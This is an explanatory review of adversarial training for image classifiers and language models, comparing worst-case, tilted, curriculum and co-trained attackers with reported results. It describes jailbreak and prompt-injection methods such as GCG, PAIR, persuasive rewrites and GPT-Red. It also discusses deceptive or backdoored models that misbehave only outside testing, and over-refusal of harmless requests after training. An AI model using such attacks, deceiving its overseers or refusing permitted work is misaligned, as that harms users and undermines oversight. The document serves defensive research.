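# How strong should the attackers be in safety training? Worst-case, graded, realistic and co-trained attackers compared

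## What attacker strength means and how a training run sets it

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to manipulate. An attacker produces inputs that make the model fail, and the model then trains on those inputs with the correct behaviour as its target. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 2014, when researchers trained neural networks on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with small distortions that caused mistakes. Most of the early work concerned image classifiers.

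Developers now use the method on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Attacks on these models are mostly text. A jailbreak is a user prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. This text is often in a web page or email that the model reads during a task.

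Every such training run needs attacks, and the developer has to choose what kind. It can train against the most damaging attacks it can find, start with weak ones and raise the difficulty, imitate the attacks that people send in practice, or train an attacker alongside the model so that each learns from the other. The choice affects more than security, because attacks take computing time to produce and a model trained hard against them may begin to refuse harmless requests.

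### Two nested steps

The standard formulation puts one optimisation inside another. In the inner step the attacker takes the model as it stands and looks for the change to the input that most increases the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct one. In the outer step the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that altered input. Then the attacker starts again on the updated model. In symbols, training looks for

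min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for the correct output and δ for the attacker's change. Δ is the set of allowed changes, and E is the average over the training data.

Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so a training run searches for an approximation. For images, the usual method is projected gradient descent. The algorithm finds the direction of change in each pixel that raises the loss, takes a small step that way, moves the result back inside Δ if it has left, and repeats. Early methods took a single step, and according to Bai and colleagues, the resulting models remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks. The case for worst-case training depends largely on whether a multi-step search gets close enough to the true maximum.

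*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two steps to language models. Its attacker shifts the numerical vectors that the model uses to represent words, rather than the words themselves. This is called continuous adversarial training, and it takes far less compute than searching over actual words. For each harmful request, the loss is the log-probability of a harmful answer minus the log-probability of a refusal. The attacker pushes this loss up, and the training update pushes it down. A separate term penalises the model for drifting from its original answers on a set of ordinary conversations. Without a term like this, a model could do well on the rest of the objective by refusing everything.

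When the attacker is itself a language model, the inner step more closely resembles how a person would work. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI built mainly to find prompt injections. The training software picks a task for the defending model, a place where hostile text could appear, such as a tool's output, and a goal for the attacker. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the attack before submitting a final version. A checker gives no reward for attacks that break the rules. The software inserts each valid attack and lets the defender continue from that point. It then scores the attacker on whether it reached its goal and the defender on whether it finished its original task. The training update is based on these scores.

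### Where the attacks enter a language model's training

A language model is first pretrained to predict text from a very large collection. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the model writes its own answers, and training makes an answer more likely if human raters or an automated grader score it highly. Adversarial training can be part of either stage after pretraining. According to Wallace and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning needs a complete demonstration of the right response to each attack, while reinforcement learning needs only the attack and a way to reward proper behaviour.

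*Yuvion LLM* (2026) describes a content-safety model trained first on supervised examples, which give it broad competence across safety tasks and a consistent answer format, and then with reinforcement learning, which refines its decisions on ambiguous and manipulated inputs. OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, alongside the ordinary tasks that teach the model to be useful.

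Attacks increasingly come from automated red teaming, in which software probes a model for faults. Google DeepMind (2025) built such a system for its Gemini models because manual search was slow and the models changed quickly. According to the company's account, quoted in SecurityWeek, the system generated prompt injections aimed at sensitive information, and fine-tuning on them taught Gemini to ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's original request. The training target for a prompt injection is therefore a finished task, while for a jailbreak it is normally a refusal or a safe partial answer. In both cases, the "max" in the formula is only as strong as the attacks the red-teaming system finds, so a weak system produces weak training whatever the formula specifies.

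### What makes an attacker strong

An attacker's strength is how close it comes to finding the most damaging input the threat model allows. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker may change, what it knows and what counts as success. People use "stronger attack" to mean at least four different things, and a training run can increase any one of them without changing the others.

The size of the allowed change is simple to measure in image work, where many experiments let each pixel move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. A larger limit makes more damaging inputs available but doesn't help the attacker find them. Text has no equally natural measure. The threat model for GPT-Red instead limits where the attacker can make changes, allowing it to alter only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files. Hu and colleagues removed the size limit on their changes to word vectors,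 so only the number of search steps determined how damaging the attack became.

Search effort is the number of steps a gradient method takes or the number of attempts an attacking language model makes. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker a budget of queries to the defender and found that its success rose with the budget. Success rose faster when the attacker refined its attack from one query to the next than when it made independent tries, so two attackers with the same budget can differ a good deal in strength.

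An attacker's access to the model ranges from its full parameters ("white-box"), which gradient methods need, to its outputs alone ("black-box"). GPT-Red is between the two. It can read the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace, and it has a limited number of queries. After a query it sometimes sees the defender's whole transcript and often the probabilities behind it. A developer always has white-box access to its own model, so the attacker it uses in training can have more access than any outsider will, at least until the parameters leak or the developer publishes them.

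Attacker strength also depends on how capable the attacking model is. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The researchers first fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse, then had them use four published methods in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. Four early models from Meta's Llama family resisted attacks better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning.

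If the pattern holds, an attacker's strength depends partly on the model it attacks, so an attacker that was strong against last year's system may be weak against this year's. The attackers in the study were open models now well behind the frontier, so applying the pattern to today's models is an extrapolation. Training can also improve an attacker's skill. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used reinforcement learning, with another language model as judge, to make an attacker better even at goals it wasn't trained on.

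Stronger attacks are not reliably more varied. Hu and colleagues compared an attack that optimises a string against one model with prompts from a diffusion language model, a text generator that can start from a harmful answer and fill in requests likely to lead to it. The diffusion model's prompts resembled one another much less (an average similarity of 0.178, the lowest of the methods compared) and worked better on five other models that the search had not targeted. Hu and colleagues think this partly explains why a model can refuse an elaborate optimised attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or in another language.

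In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker that trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies, and adding many different defenders counteracted this. Other researchers pursue variety directly. *ReSI* (2026) describes one approach that rewards an attacker for novelty and another that searches for good attacks across categories of risk and styles of attack. A model described as trained on "stronger attacks" may therefore have seen only a few kinds of attack.

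### One formula for the options

A developer who has several attackers to hand must still decide how much each should count. The share of training attacks that comes from each attacker, or each level of strength, is the strength distribution, and it may change as training goes on. A single expression covers the main possibilities. Take a reference population of attacks a, each with its share, and let L be the model's loss under an attack. Training then minimises

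T log E[exp(L/T)]

where E averages over the population and T, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how sharply training favours the most damaging attacks.

When T is large, exp(L/T) is close to 1 + L/T, so its average is close to 1 + E[L]/T. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by T then gives roughly E[L], the average loss. When T is near zero, the largest exponential is much larger than the others. If the worst attack has share p and loss M, the expression is roughly M + T log p, which approaches the worst-case loss M as T shrinks to zero.

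*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) argues for using this objective across machine learning, writing t for 1/T. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) equates the objective's population version with the "entropic risk" in a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) applies the objective to the possible distortions of a single image.

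Suppose a model faces three attackers. A common one supplies 90% of attacks and succeeds 1% of the time. A middling one supplies 9% and succeeds 20% of the time. A rare, strong one supplies 1% and succeeds 90% of the time. Li and colleagues show that an attacker with success rate L has a weight in the model's update equal to its share of attacks times exp(L/T), rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

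| Temperature | Objective | Weight on common attacker | Weight on middling attacker | Weight on strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (plain average) | 3.6% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 87% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Near zero (worst case) | 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the change happens in the narrow range between T = 1 and T = 0.1. As T falls from 1 to 0.1, the strong attacker goes from having a marginal influence on the update to determining nearly all of it. The common attacker ends up with almost no influence, even though it still sends nine in ten attacks.

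The 44% in the fourth row is a success rate minus a penalty, so nobody would observe it as a success rate. A derivation in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula equals the best score open to an attacker that may shift the shares in its own favour but is penalised for doing so. The penalty is T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. At T = 0.1 the shifted mixture succeeds about 88% of the time and the penalty is about 44 points. A lower temperature makes the penalty for a given shift smaller. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) uses temperature in a closely related way for simulated robots, where an adversary at infinite temperature acts at random and one near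 zero always picks the most damaging action.

The four choices of attacker differ in how they set T and the population. Worst-case training lowers T towards zero over a population that contains the strongest attacks available. Training against realistic attackers keeps T large and focuses on matching the population's shares to what the model will meet in deployment. Curriculum adversarial training changes T or the population over time, from weak to strong. In self-play, the attacker learns while the model does, so the population changes in response to the model. A developer can also weight each successful attack in L by the harm it does.

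The formula gives an attack with a share of zero a weight of zero at any temperature, so "worst case" means only the worst attack in the population. Robey and colleagues make this point formally for image distortions, and Zhang and colleagues concede that reweighting hard examples gives no guarantee against attacks of a substantially different kind. Training on a collection of weak attacks is therefore still weak at a near-zero temperature. T is also in the same units as L, so the effect of a given temperature depends on how far apart the losses are. In the invented example, a value of 0.1 gives the strong attacker 98% of the weight. The same value would produce pure worst-case training if the losses differed by hundreds, and would barely depart from the plain average if they differed by only a thousandth. Robey and colleagues add that the temperature has no clear relation to how robust the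 resulting model is, and that training becomes unstable when it is very low.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, also move between the two extremes, using a family of mathematical norms. They argue that what people want from robustness probably lies somewhere in the middle. Robey and colleagues instead use a tolerance, which ignores a fixed small share of the attacks and defends against the worst of the rest. The tolerance is easier to interpret, but in the invented example a value of 2% would drop the strong attacker completely. Ignoring rare attacks seems reasonable for random distortions of an image, but it is harder to justify when somebody can search for the ignored attacks.

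Li and colleagues proved, for a family of fairly simple statistical models, that as the temperature T falls, the trained model's largest loss never rises and its average loss never falls. Results on language models are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues applied the formula across a set of harmful prompts, each already under attack through its word vectors, and trained the open model Mistral-7B several ways. With plain averaging, attacks succeeded 44.1% of the time. Recomputing the temperature for every batch of examples cut that to 20.6%, while fixing it at one particular value gave 53.6%, worse than no reweighting. They also varied how far the prompts' weights could move from equal shares. Protection improved up to a moderate point and then got worse, perhaps because training had concentrated on a handful of extreme examples. The tests covered only 40 harmful requests, so small differences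 mean little, but the larger ones suggest that moving towards the worst case can backfire even if the only goal is to stop attacks.

### The two outcomes to compare

Attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker gets the failure it wants. These two rates can differ widely. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, then 5% of attacks succeed, but after 25 attempts per case, about 72% of cases have had at least one success. Panfilov and colleagues count the best of up to 25 tries. Wallace and colleagues count cases with at least one success when they study search effort, but report an average across attempts when they compare successive GPT models. Counting cases is suitable when a single breach does the damage, while averaging over attempts better measures how often a given attack succeeds. It is easy to compare the two types of figure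 by mistake.

Benign performance is how well the model serves ordinary, harmless requests. It includes both accuracy and willingness to answer, because a model can keep all its knowledge and still over-refuse, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues' results show why both need measuring. On Llama-3-8B, one version of their method cut average attack success from 6.25% to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 64.2% to 63.6%, but the score on 40 simple harmless queries fell from 100% to 65%.

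Zhang and colleagues present this as the main exception to a generally favourable pattern, but their figures include a steeper fall. On another model, Zephyr-7B, one variant roughly halved attack success, from 22.6% to 12.1%, but lowered the harmless-query score from 97.5% to 47.5%. With a different base method, which mixes changes to word vectors with changes to the text itself, Zephyr reached zero attack success and answered all the harmless queries. The drop in harmless-query scores evidently depends on more than how strongly training emphasises the worst attacks.

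## The case for training against the strongest attacker

Developers usually give two reasons for training against the strongest attacker they can build. The first is that someone who wants to break a model can pick whichever attack works best, so the model's weakest point matters more than its average performance. The second is that a model that withstands the most damaging input in a set also withstands all the others, so the developer doesn't have to predict what people will try.

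*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave this argument its standard form. Many earlier defences for image classifiers targeted particular attacks. Mądry and colleagues proposed defining the full set of changes to an image that a model must withstand, then training the model against the worst of them. They call this min-max objective a saddle-point problem.

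The guarantee follows from the definition of a maximum. If the worst allowed change to an image causes a loss of at most 0.1, then so does every other allowed change, and the average loss over any mixture of them is also at most 0.1. This covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the allowed set. A developer who trains on a forecast of real attacks has no such guarantee if the forecast is wrong.

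### Finding the worst input and learning from it

The search method is projected gradient descent. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used the common limit of 8 on the change to each pixel value. The search started from a random point within that limit and moved every pixel by 2 at each step, in whichever direction raised the loss. In symbols, one step is

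xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where ∇ₓ L is the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each pixel, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel past the limit back to it. The training run took seven such steps per image, then updated the model on the final image with its correct label.

A search like this climbs towards a nearby peak in the loss, but there might be a much higher peak elsewhere. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attacker relying on gradients would find much worse inputs. They compared resistance to such attackers to the standard in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if it resists opponents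 with limited computing power. They conceded that isolated, far more damaging inputs could still exist.

Training can use the gradient at the worst input, even though that input moves when the parameters change. At the worst input, no small allowed movement raises the loss further, so the shift in the input adds almost nothing to the change in loss. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, makes this exact. If there is a single worst change δ*, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to θ is the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held fixed.

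Following the gradient at a weaker attack can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose attack A causes a loss of 0.8 and attack B a loss of 0.3, and any parameter change that helps against B hurts against A. Training on B would then increase the loss from A, which is the worst case. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions don't quite hold for their networks, whose loss has kinks, and that their search finds only an approximate maximum. They cite the steady fall in loss on attacked images during training as evidence that the method works anyway.

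The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, while a network of this type could reach 95.2% with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 64.2% against attacks built on a separately trained copy of the network, 56.1% against a one-step attack on the network itself and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. On handwritten digits, an easier task, accuracy was 98.8% without attacks and 89.3% under the strongest attack. These scores are from 2017, so they are useful for understanding the method but are little guide to how the best image models perform today.

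The results fit the claim that training against a strong attack also protects against weaker ones. But when the allowed changes were large, networks trained on the weaker one-step attacks had no resistance to the multi-step search, because they had overfitted to the narrow range of images that the one-step method produces.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee requires a search that nearly solves the inner problem. Any search finds a loss at or below the true maximum, so measured robustness is an upper limit on the real figure. On CIFAR-10, increasing the search from 7 steps to 20 lowered the network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. On the digits, a search with 100 steps and 20 restarts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. Mądry and colleagues also cite a study that reported 70% accuracy against one-step attacks, with a limit loose enough that a worst-case attacker could have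 turned every image uniformly grey, which would have left the classifier guessing.

Training must also make the worst-case loss small, which the objective alone can't ensure. At 45.8% accuracy, the model still misclassifies more than half of the photographs under attack. Small networks did much worse when trained against the multi-step attack, giving every image the same label even though ordinary training could make them accurate. Starting with weaker attacks is one response to this failure.

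The hardest requirement to meet is that the allowed set contain the attacks people will really use. The digit classifier resisted attacks up to the limit used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond it. Mądry and colleagues chose their pixel limit as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and say that better measures of similarity are needed. Text lacks even an agreed stand-in, because a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot can reword, translate, lengthen or split up a request.

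### When one failure is too many

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have a further reason to want worst-case guarantees. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with splitting the alignment problem into overseeing a system well enough to give it a good training signal, and avoiding catastrophes. Christiano argues that good average behaviour isn't enough to avoid catastrophes, because a powerful system could do irreversible damage by failing once.

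Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* includes a simple calculation of the risk that remains after clean tests. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in n independent tests, and that every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand. The chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is then m/(n + m + 1). After a million clean tests, the chance of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and 50% over the next million. These figures assume that deployment looks exactly like testing. Hubinger's main concern is a deceptive model that looks for differences between the two and misbehaves only when it finds one. Random testing is unlikely to catch such a model, which is a reason to have an attacker search for failures.

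Christiano wants to guarantee that the model always behaves "acceptably", which is a narrower requirement than accuracy. An honest mistake or a failure to do anything interesting counts as acceptable. Christiano hopes this requirement would not make a hard training problem much harder. That partly answers the objection that worst-case training is too demanding. However, a model that refused every request would also meet the requirement, so usefulness would have to come from ordinary, average-case training.

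An attacker that has to write an actual input can't trigger some failures. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number published as a factoring challenge. A training attacker can't produce the factors, but the model could easily check them if somebody published them after deployment.

Christiano's solution is to "relax" the attacker's task. The attacker only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and training penalises the model if an overseer judges that it would behave unacceptably there. Unlike a real attacker, this one can use situations that nobody can construct. If the model is safe under every description, it should be safe on every real input that fits one.

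The descriptions need some restriction, because no model could pass a test that described "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone". Christiano would exclude such descriptions. Hubinger would instead weight each description by how likely it is to come up in deployment, so even this very demanding form of worst-case training draws partly on realistic frequencies. The larger difficulty is that the overseer can't generate the inputs either, yet has to predict how the model would behave on them. Hubinger expects success to depend heavily on tools for inspecting a model's internals, and on whether a deceptive model could fool them.

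### Training on optimised text

For language models, the most literal version of worst-case training is to search for the most damaging text. After simpler attempts had given negative results, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called R2D2 in *HarmBench*. Its attacker is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which optimises a string added to a harmful request to make the model more likely to comply. GCG was the most effective attack they had found on robust models, but producing a single attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on a data-centre chip.

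To reduce the computation this requires, R2D2 kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them as training went on. At each of 500 updates, it drew eight attacks from the pool, improved each with five search steps against the current model, and trained the model to refuse them. It restarted a fifth of the pool every 50 updates to keep the attacks varied. It also trained the model on ordinary conversations to preserve its usefulness. The run took 16 hours on eight chips.

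After R2D2 training, GCG succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while a comparable model without the training scored 6.5. R2D2 helped against every attack tested, but less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need several different kinds of attack.

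The R2D2 model also had a serious fault that its MT-Bench score did not show. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the model refused to answer "Tell me a story" but would tell one when asked politely. Polite phrasing also got it to comply with harmful requests. The harmful examples in the training data were mostly phrased as commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. Training against a strong attacker did not prevent this, because the attacker changed only the string added to each request and left the style of the request unchanged.

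### Attacking the numbers inside the model

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed continuous adversarial training as an alternative that takes less compute. It attacks word vectors instead of text. Searching text takes a lot of compute because the attacker has to swap whole tokens (words or parts of words) and test the results, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with length. With vectors, one gradient calculation gives a useful direction for changing every number at once. Their attacker needed 10 forward passes through the model per example, compared with 2,565 for R2D2's, and one training update took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,568.

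They report at least 299 times less computation than R2D2 over a full run, but that figure counts passes through the model, which exaggerates the practical saving. Dékány and colleagues later compared the methods and estimated that training one 7-billion-parameter model cost $192 with R2D2 and $20 with continuous attacks.

Within a given distance of the original vectors, the worst vector attack is at least as damaging as the worst replacement word, because the attacker can also use points that match no real token. But Xhonneux and colleagues limited each change to between 5% and 10% of a typical vector's size, which probably excludes most other words. Their attacker also can't add tokens or rewrite the request. Most text attacks therefore lie outside the set the model trains on, so the saddle-point guarantee doesn't cover them and any protection against them has to come from generalisation.

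Good evidence suggests that some protection carries over. Across versions of the small model Gemma, loss under vector attacks and loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99. The same fine-tuning without attacks didn't improve robustness, so the gain came from the attacks. Searching harder mattered less than it had for images. Training with a one-step attack gave about as much protection as training with ten steps, though it reduced usefulness slightly more. This may be consistent with Mądry and colleagues, who found one-step attacks adequate when the allowed change was small enough for the loss to be nearly linear. Larger changes to the vectors made Gemma more robust but less useful, and at the extreme the model was useless.

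Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical explanation for the carry-over. They study a simplified transformer that learns to solve regression problems from examples in its input. An attacker alters the vectors during training and the examples themselves during testing. The bound they prove on the test error has a main term proportional to

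Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

where ε is the size of the vector changes in training and the σᵢ measure how much the model stretches its input in different directions when it turns it into vectors. A larger ε makes this term smaller if the σᵢ stay fixed. That is a long way from showing that a chatbot will resist jailbreaks. It is an upper bound with a constant left over, the σᵢ themselves depend on training, and the simplified model is linear where real ones are not.

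In Fu and Wang's experiments, continuous adversarial training made models harder to attack but worsened their ordinary answers. On Mistral-7B, it cut GCG's average success over repeated attempts from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the share of ordinary answers that a grader preferred to those of an older reference model fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success fell from 71.2% to 20.6%, and the preference share fell much less, from 91.1% to 77.1%. When they added a penalty that evens out the σᵢ on Vicuna-7B, the preference share rose from 36.7% to 65.1% and protection weakened slightly. However, they also cut the weight of the safety part of the objective to a fifth of its previous value. This may explain much of the gain, since varying the penalty's strength made little consistent difference.

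In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, instead of its input. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that fine-tuning tends to suppress harmful abilities without removing them. Later layers represent more abstract features than the input does, so they hoped attacks there would reach the mechanisms behind the unwanted behaviour. Their attacker changes activations at four points spread through the network to steer the model towards a specific harmful answer, while the model is trained to refuse.

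They combined this with attacks on the word vectors and compared the result with plain refusal training on Llama-3-8B. The success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.3% for PAIR, from 3.9% to 0.9% for GCG, and from 13.5% to 6.8% for an attack that writes the start of the model's answer. MMLU accuracy was 61.3%, down from 63.9%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of benign requests. Because the training used both kinds of internal attack, these figures don't isolate the effect of the deeper one.

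The method also helps with the problem that led Christiano to relax the attacker's task. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily write an input that sets it off. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which ordinary adversarial training made a backdoor stronger. Changing the activations can bring out the behaviour without the trigger, and adding such attacks to standard fine-tuning removed backdoors more effectively than fine-tuning alone. Unlike relaxed adversarial training, the method doesn't need an overseer to predict what the model would do, but it doesn't guarantee that the attacker has brought out every hidden behaviour.

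### Combining text and vector attacks

*MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) is designed to get the coverage of text attacks with close to the compute of vector attacks. It first rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then runs the vector search around the rewritten version. If R(x) is the set of rewrites of a request x, the attacker can reach any x′ + δ with x′ in R(x) and δ within the size limit. In half of the training batches, the search starts from the plain request instead.

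They tested this and the earlier methods on the same 40 harmful requests with seven kinds of attack, including making the request directly. On their strictest measure, a request is broken if at least one attack succeeds. They also used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to expose over-refusal. The results below are for Zephyr-7B.

| Training | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | MMLU accuracy | XSTest requests answered |
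|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 56.2% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 56.1% | 33.6% |
| Continuous | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Latent | 45.0% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 55.4% | 93.2% |
| Rewrites only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 56.4% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 55.8% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 55.9% | 56.4% |

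R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but more than three quarters of the requests still succeeded with at least one other attack. Persuasive rewrites, which are far easier to produce than GCG strings, worked on 65% of them. This doesn't refute the saddle-point argument, because the rewrites were never in the set of attacks allowed in R2D2's training. Hu and colleagues distinguish between failing to find the worst input near a training example and having training examples that cover too little of what people might write. They argue that standard methods handle the first problem fairly well but neglect the second.

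Some of the comparisons are uncertain. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR broke the R2D2 model 40% of the time and their own Zephyr model 10% of the time, almost the reverse of the figures here. With only 40 requests, and an attack that depends on what another language model happens to write, it is unclear which of the two resists PAIR better. The latent result probably also understates how well the method works. Dékány and colleagues had to train the latent Zephyr model themselves and found the settings hard to tune. The latent model that Sheshadri and colleagues released for Llama-3-8B did much better. It was broken on 40% of requests and answered 63.6% of XSTest.

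MixAT's advantage is large enough to hold despite these doubts, and two further experiments help explain it. When training used rewrites and vector attacks in separate batches, attacks succeeded on 37.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B, compared with 25% when the vector search started from the rewrites. When all the attacks were generated in advance on the original model, the figure was 52.5%. It evidently matters that attacks are generated against the current model throughout training, as the min-max formula requires.

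MixAT's main drawback is over-refusal. The share of XSTest requests answered fell from 98.0% to 40.0% on Llama-3-8B and from 98.8% to 47.2% on Qwen2.5-32B, while MMLU accuracy dropped by less than two points on each. The vector attacks seem to cause much of this over-refusal. Training on rewrites alone left all four models in the main comparison far more willing to answer, and Qwen2.5-32B still answered 92% of XSTest requests. But at least one attack succeeded against that version of Qwen2.5-32B on every harmful request, compared with 7.5% of requests under MixAT.

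## The case for starting weak and raising the strength

A model trained against a strong attacker from the first update may fail to learn at all, as when Mądry and colleagues' small networks gave every image the same label. It may instead learn to resist the particular attack it trains on and little else. Curriculum adversarial training is meant to avoid both problems by starting with weak attacks and moving to stronger ones as the model improves.

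Cai, Du and colleagues ran into both problems in *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) when they tried to reproduce Mądry and colleagues' method on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. One network made no progress for long stretches of training. Another learned a defence that longer attacks could usually get around. Its accuracy was 88% against the ten-step attack it trained on, but 9% against a 50-step attack and 5% against a 100-step attack.

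### How the lessons work

Cai and colleagues measure strength by the number of steps k in a projected gradient descent search. Each attack divides the pixel limit into k equal steps, so an attack with more steps can't change a pixel any more than one with fewer, but it can correct its direction more often. Training proceeds in lessons numbered by k. Lesson 0 uses unaltered images, lesson 1 uses one-step attacks, and so on up to a maximum the developer sets, which was 7 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN.

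The algorithm uses validation images, which the model doesn't train on, to decide when to start the next lesson. After each epoch (one pass through the training data) in lesson l, it calculates the share of these images that the model labels correctly under every attack with 0 to l steps. When this share has not risen for ten epochs, the algorithm restores the parameters that gave the highest share and starts the next lesson.

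This basic version shortened training but didn't make the models more robust. One reason was that the networks forgot how to resist earlier attacks. On SVHN, a network's accuracy against six-step and seven-step attacks rose to almost 100% after lesson 7, but by lesson 9 its accuracy against six-step attacks had dropped below 10%. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues used batch mixing, which fills each training batch with equal shares of examples from every attack strength used so far. In the last lesson on CIFAR-10, the strongest attack supplies only an eighth of the examples, and another eighth are unaltered images.

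The other problem was that the models had little resistance to attacks stronger than those used in training. Raising the maximum training strength doesn't solve this, because an attacker can always run a longer search. Cai and colleagues instead added quantization, which rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels before the image enters the network. They reasoned that rounding leaves the attacker a finite set of images, so a strong attack will often end on the same image as a weaker one.

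They tested the result against searches of 1 to 100 steps, a different optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner (C&W), and attacks built on other networks. An image counted as correct only if the model withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, using a DenseNet-161 network, this empirical worst-case accuracy rose from 46.18% with plain adversarial training to 69.27% with the full method. The full method's accuracy on unaltered images was 90.36%, compared with 95.70% for the same network without any adversarial training.

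### Where the gain came from

Cai and colleagues also tested the three ingredients separately and in combination. These are the worst-case accuracies on CIFAR-10 for two networks.

| Training | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.39% | 46.18% |
| Plain, with rounding | 46.27% | 47.04% |
| Curriculum | 41.09% | 41.40% |
| Mixing | 38.69% | 33.82% |
| Mixing and rounding | 39.90% | 35.33% |
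| Curriculum and mixing | 2.85% | 1.20% |
| Curriculum and rounding | 62.78% | 61.25% |
| Curriculum, mixing and rounding | 65.93% | 69.27% |

Without rounding, the curriculum made both networks less robust than plain adversarial training did. Adding batch mixing, the remedy for forgetting, brought worst-case accuracy close to zero. Yet the ResNet-50 trained with batch mixing withstood every attack of up to seven steps on 73.36% of images, compared with 45.78% for the one given plain adversarial training. It resisted the attacks used in its training very well but had almost no defence against others, which is a more severe form of the overfitting that the curriculum was supposed to cure.

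With rounding, the curriculum appears to help a great deal, raising ResNet-50 from 46.27% to 62.78% without mixing and from 39.90% to 65.93% with it. Cai and colleagues conclude that the curriculum is important but works best together with rounding and mixing. Its contribution varies, though. On SVHN, adding the curriculum to mixing and rounding raised ResNet-50's score of 72.67% by only three points, but raised DenseNet-161's score by 33.

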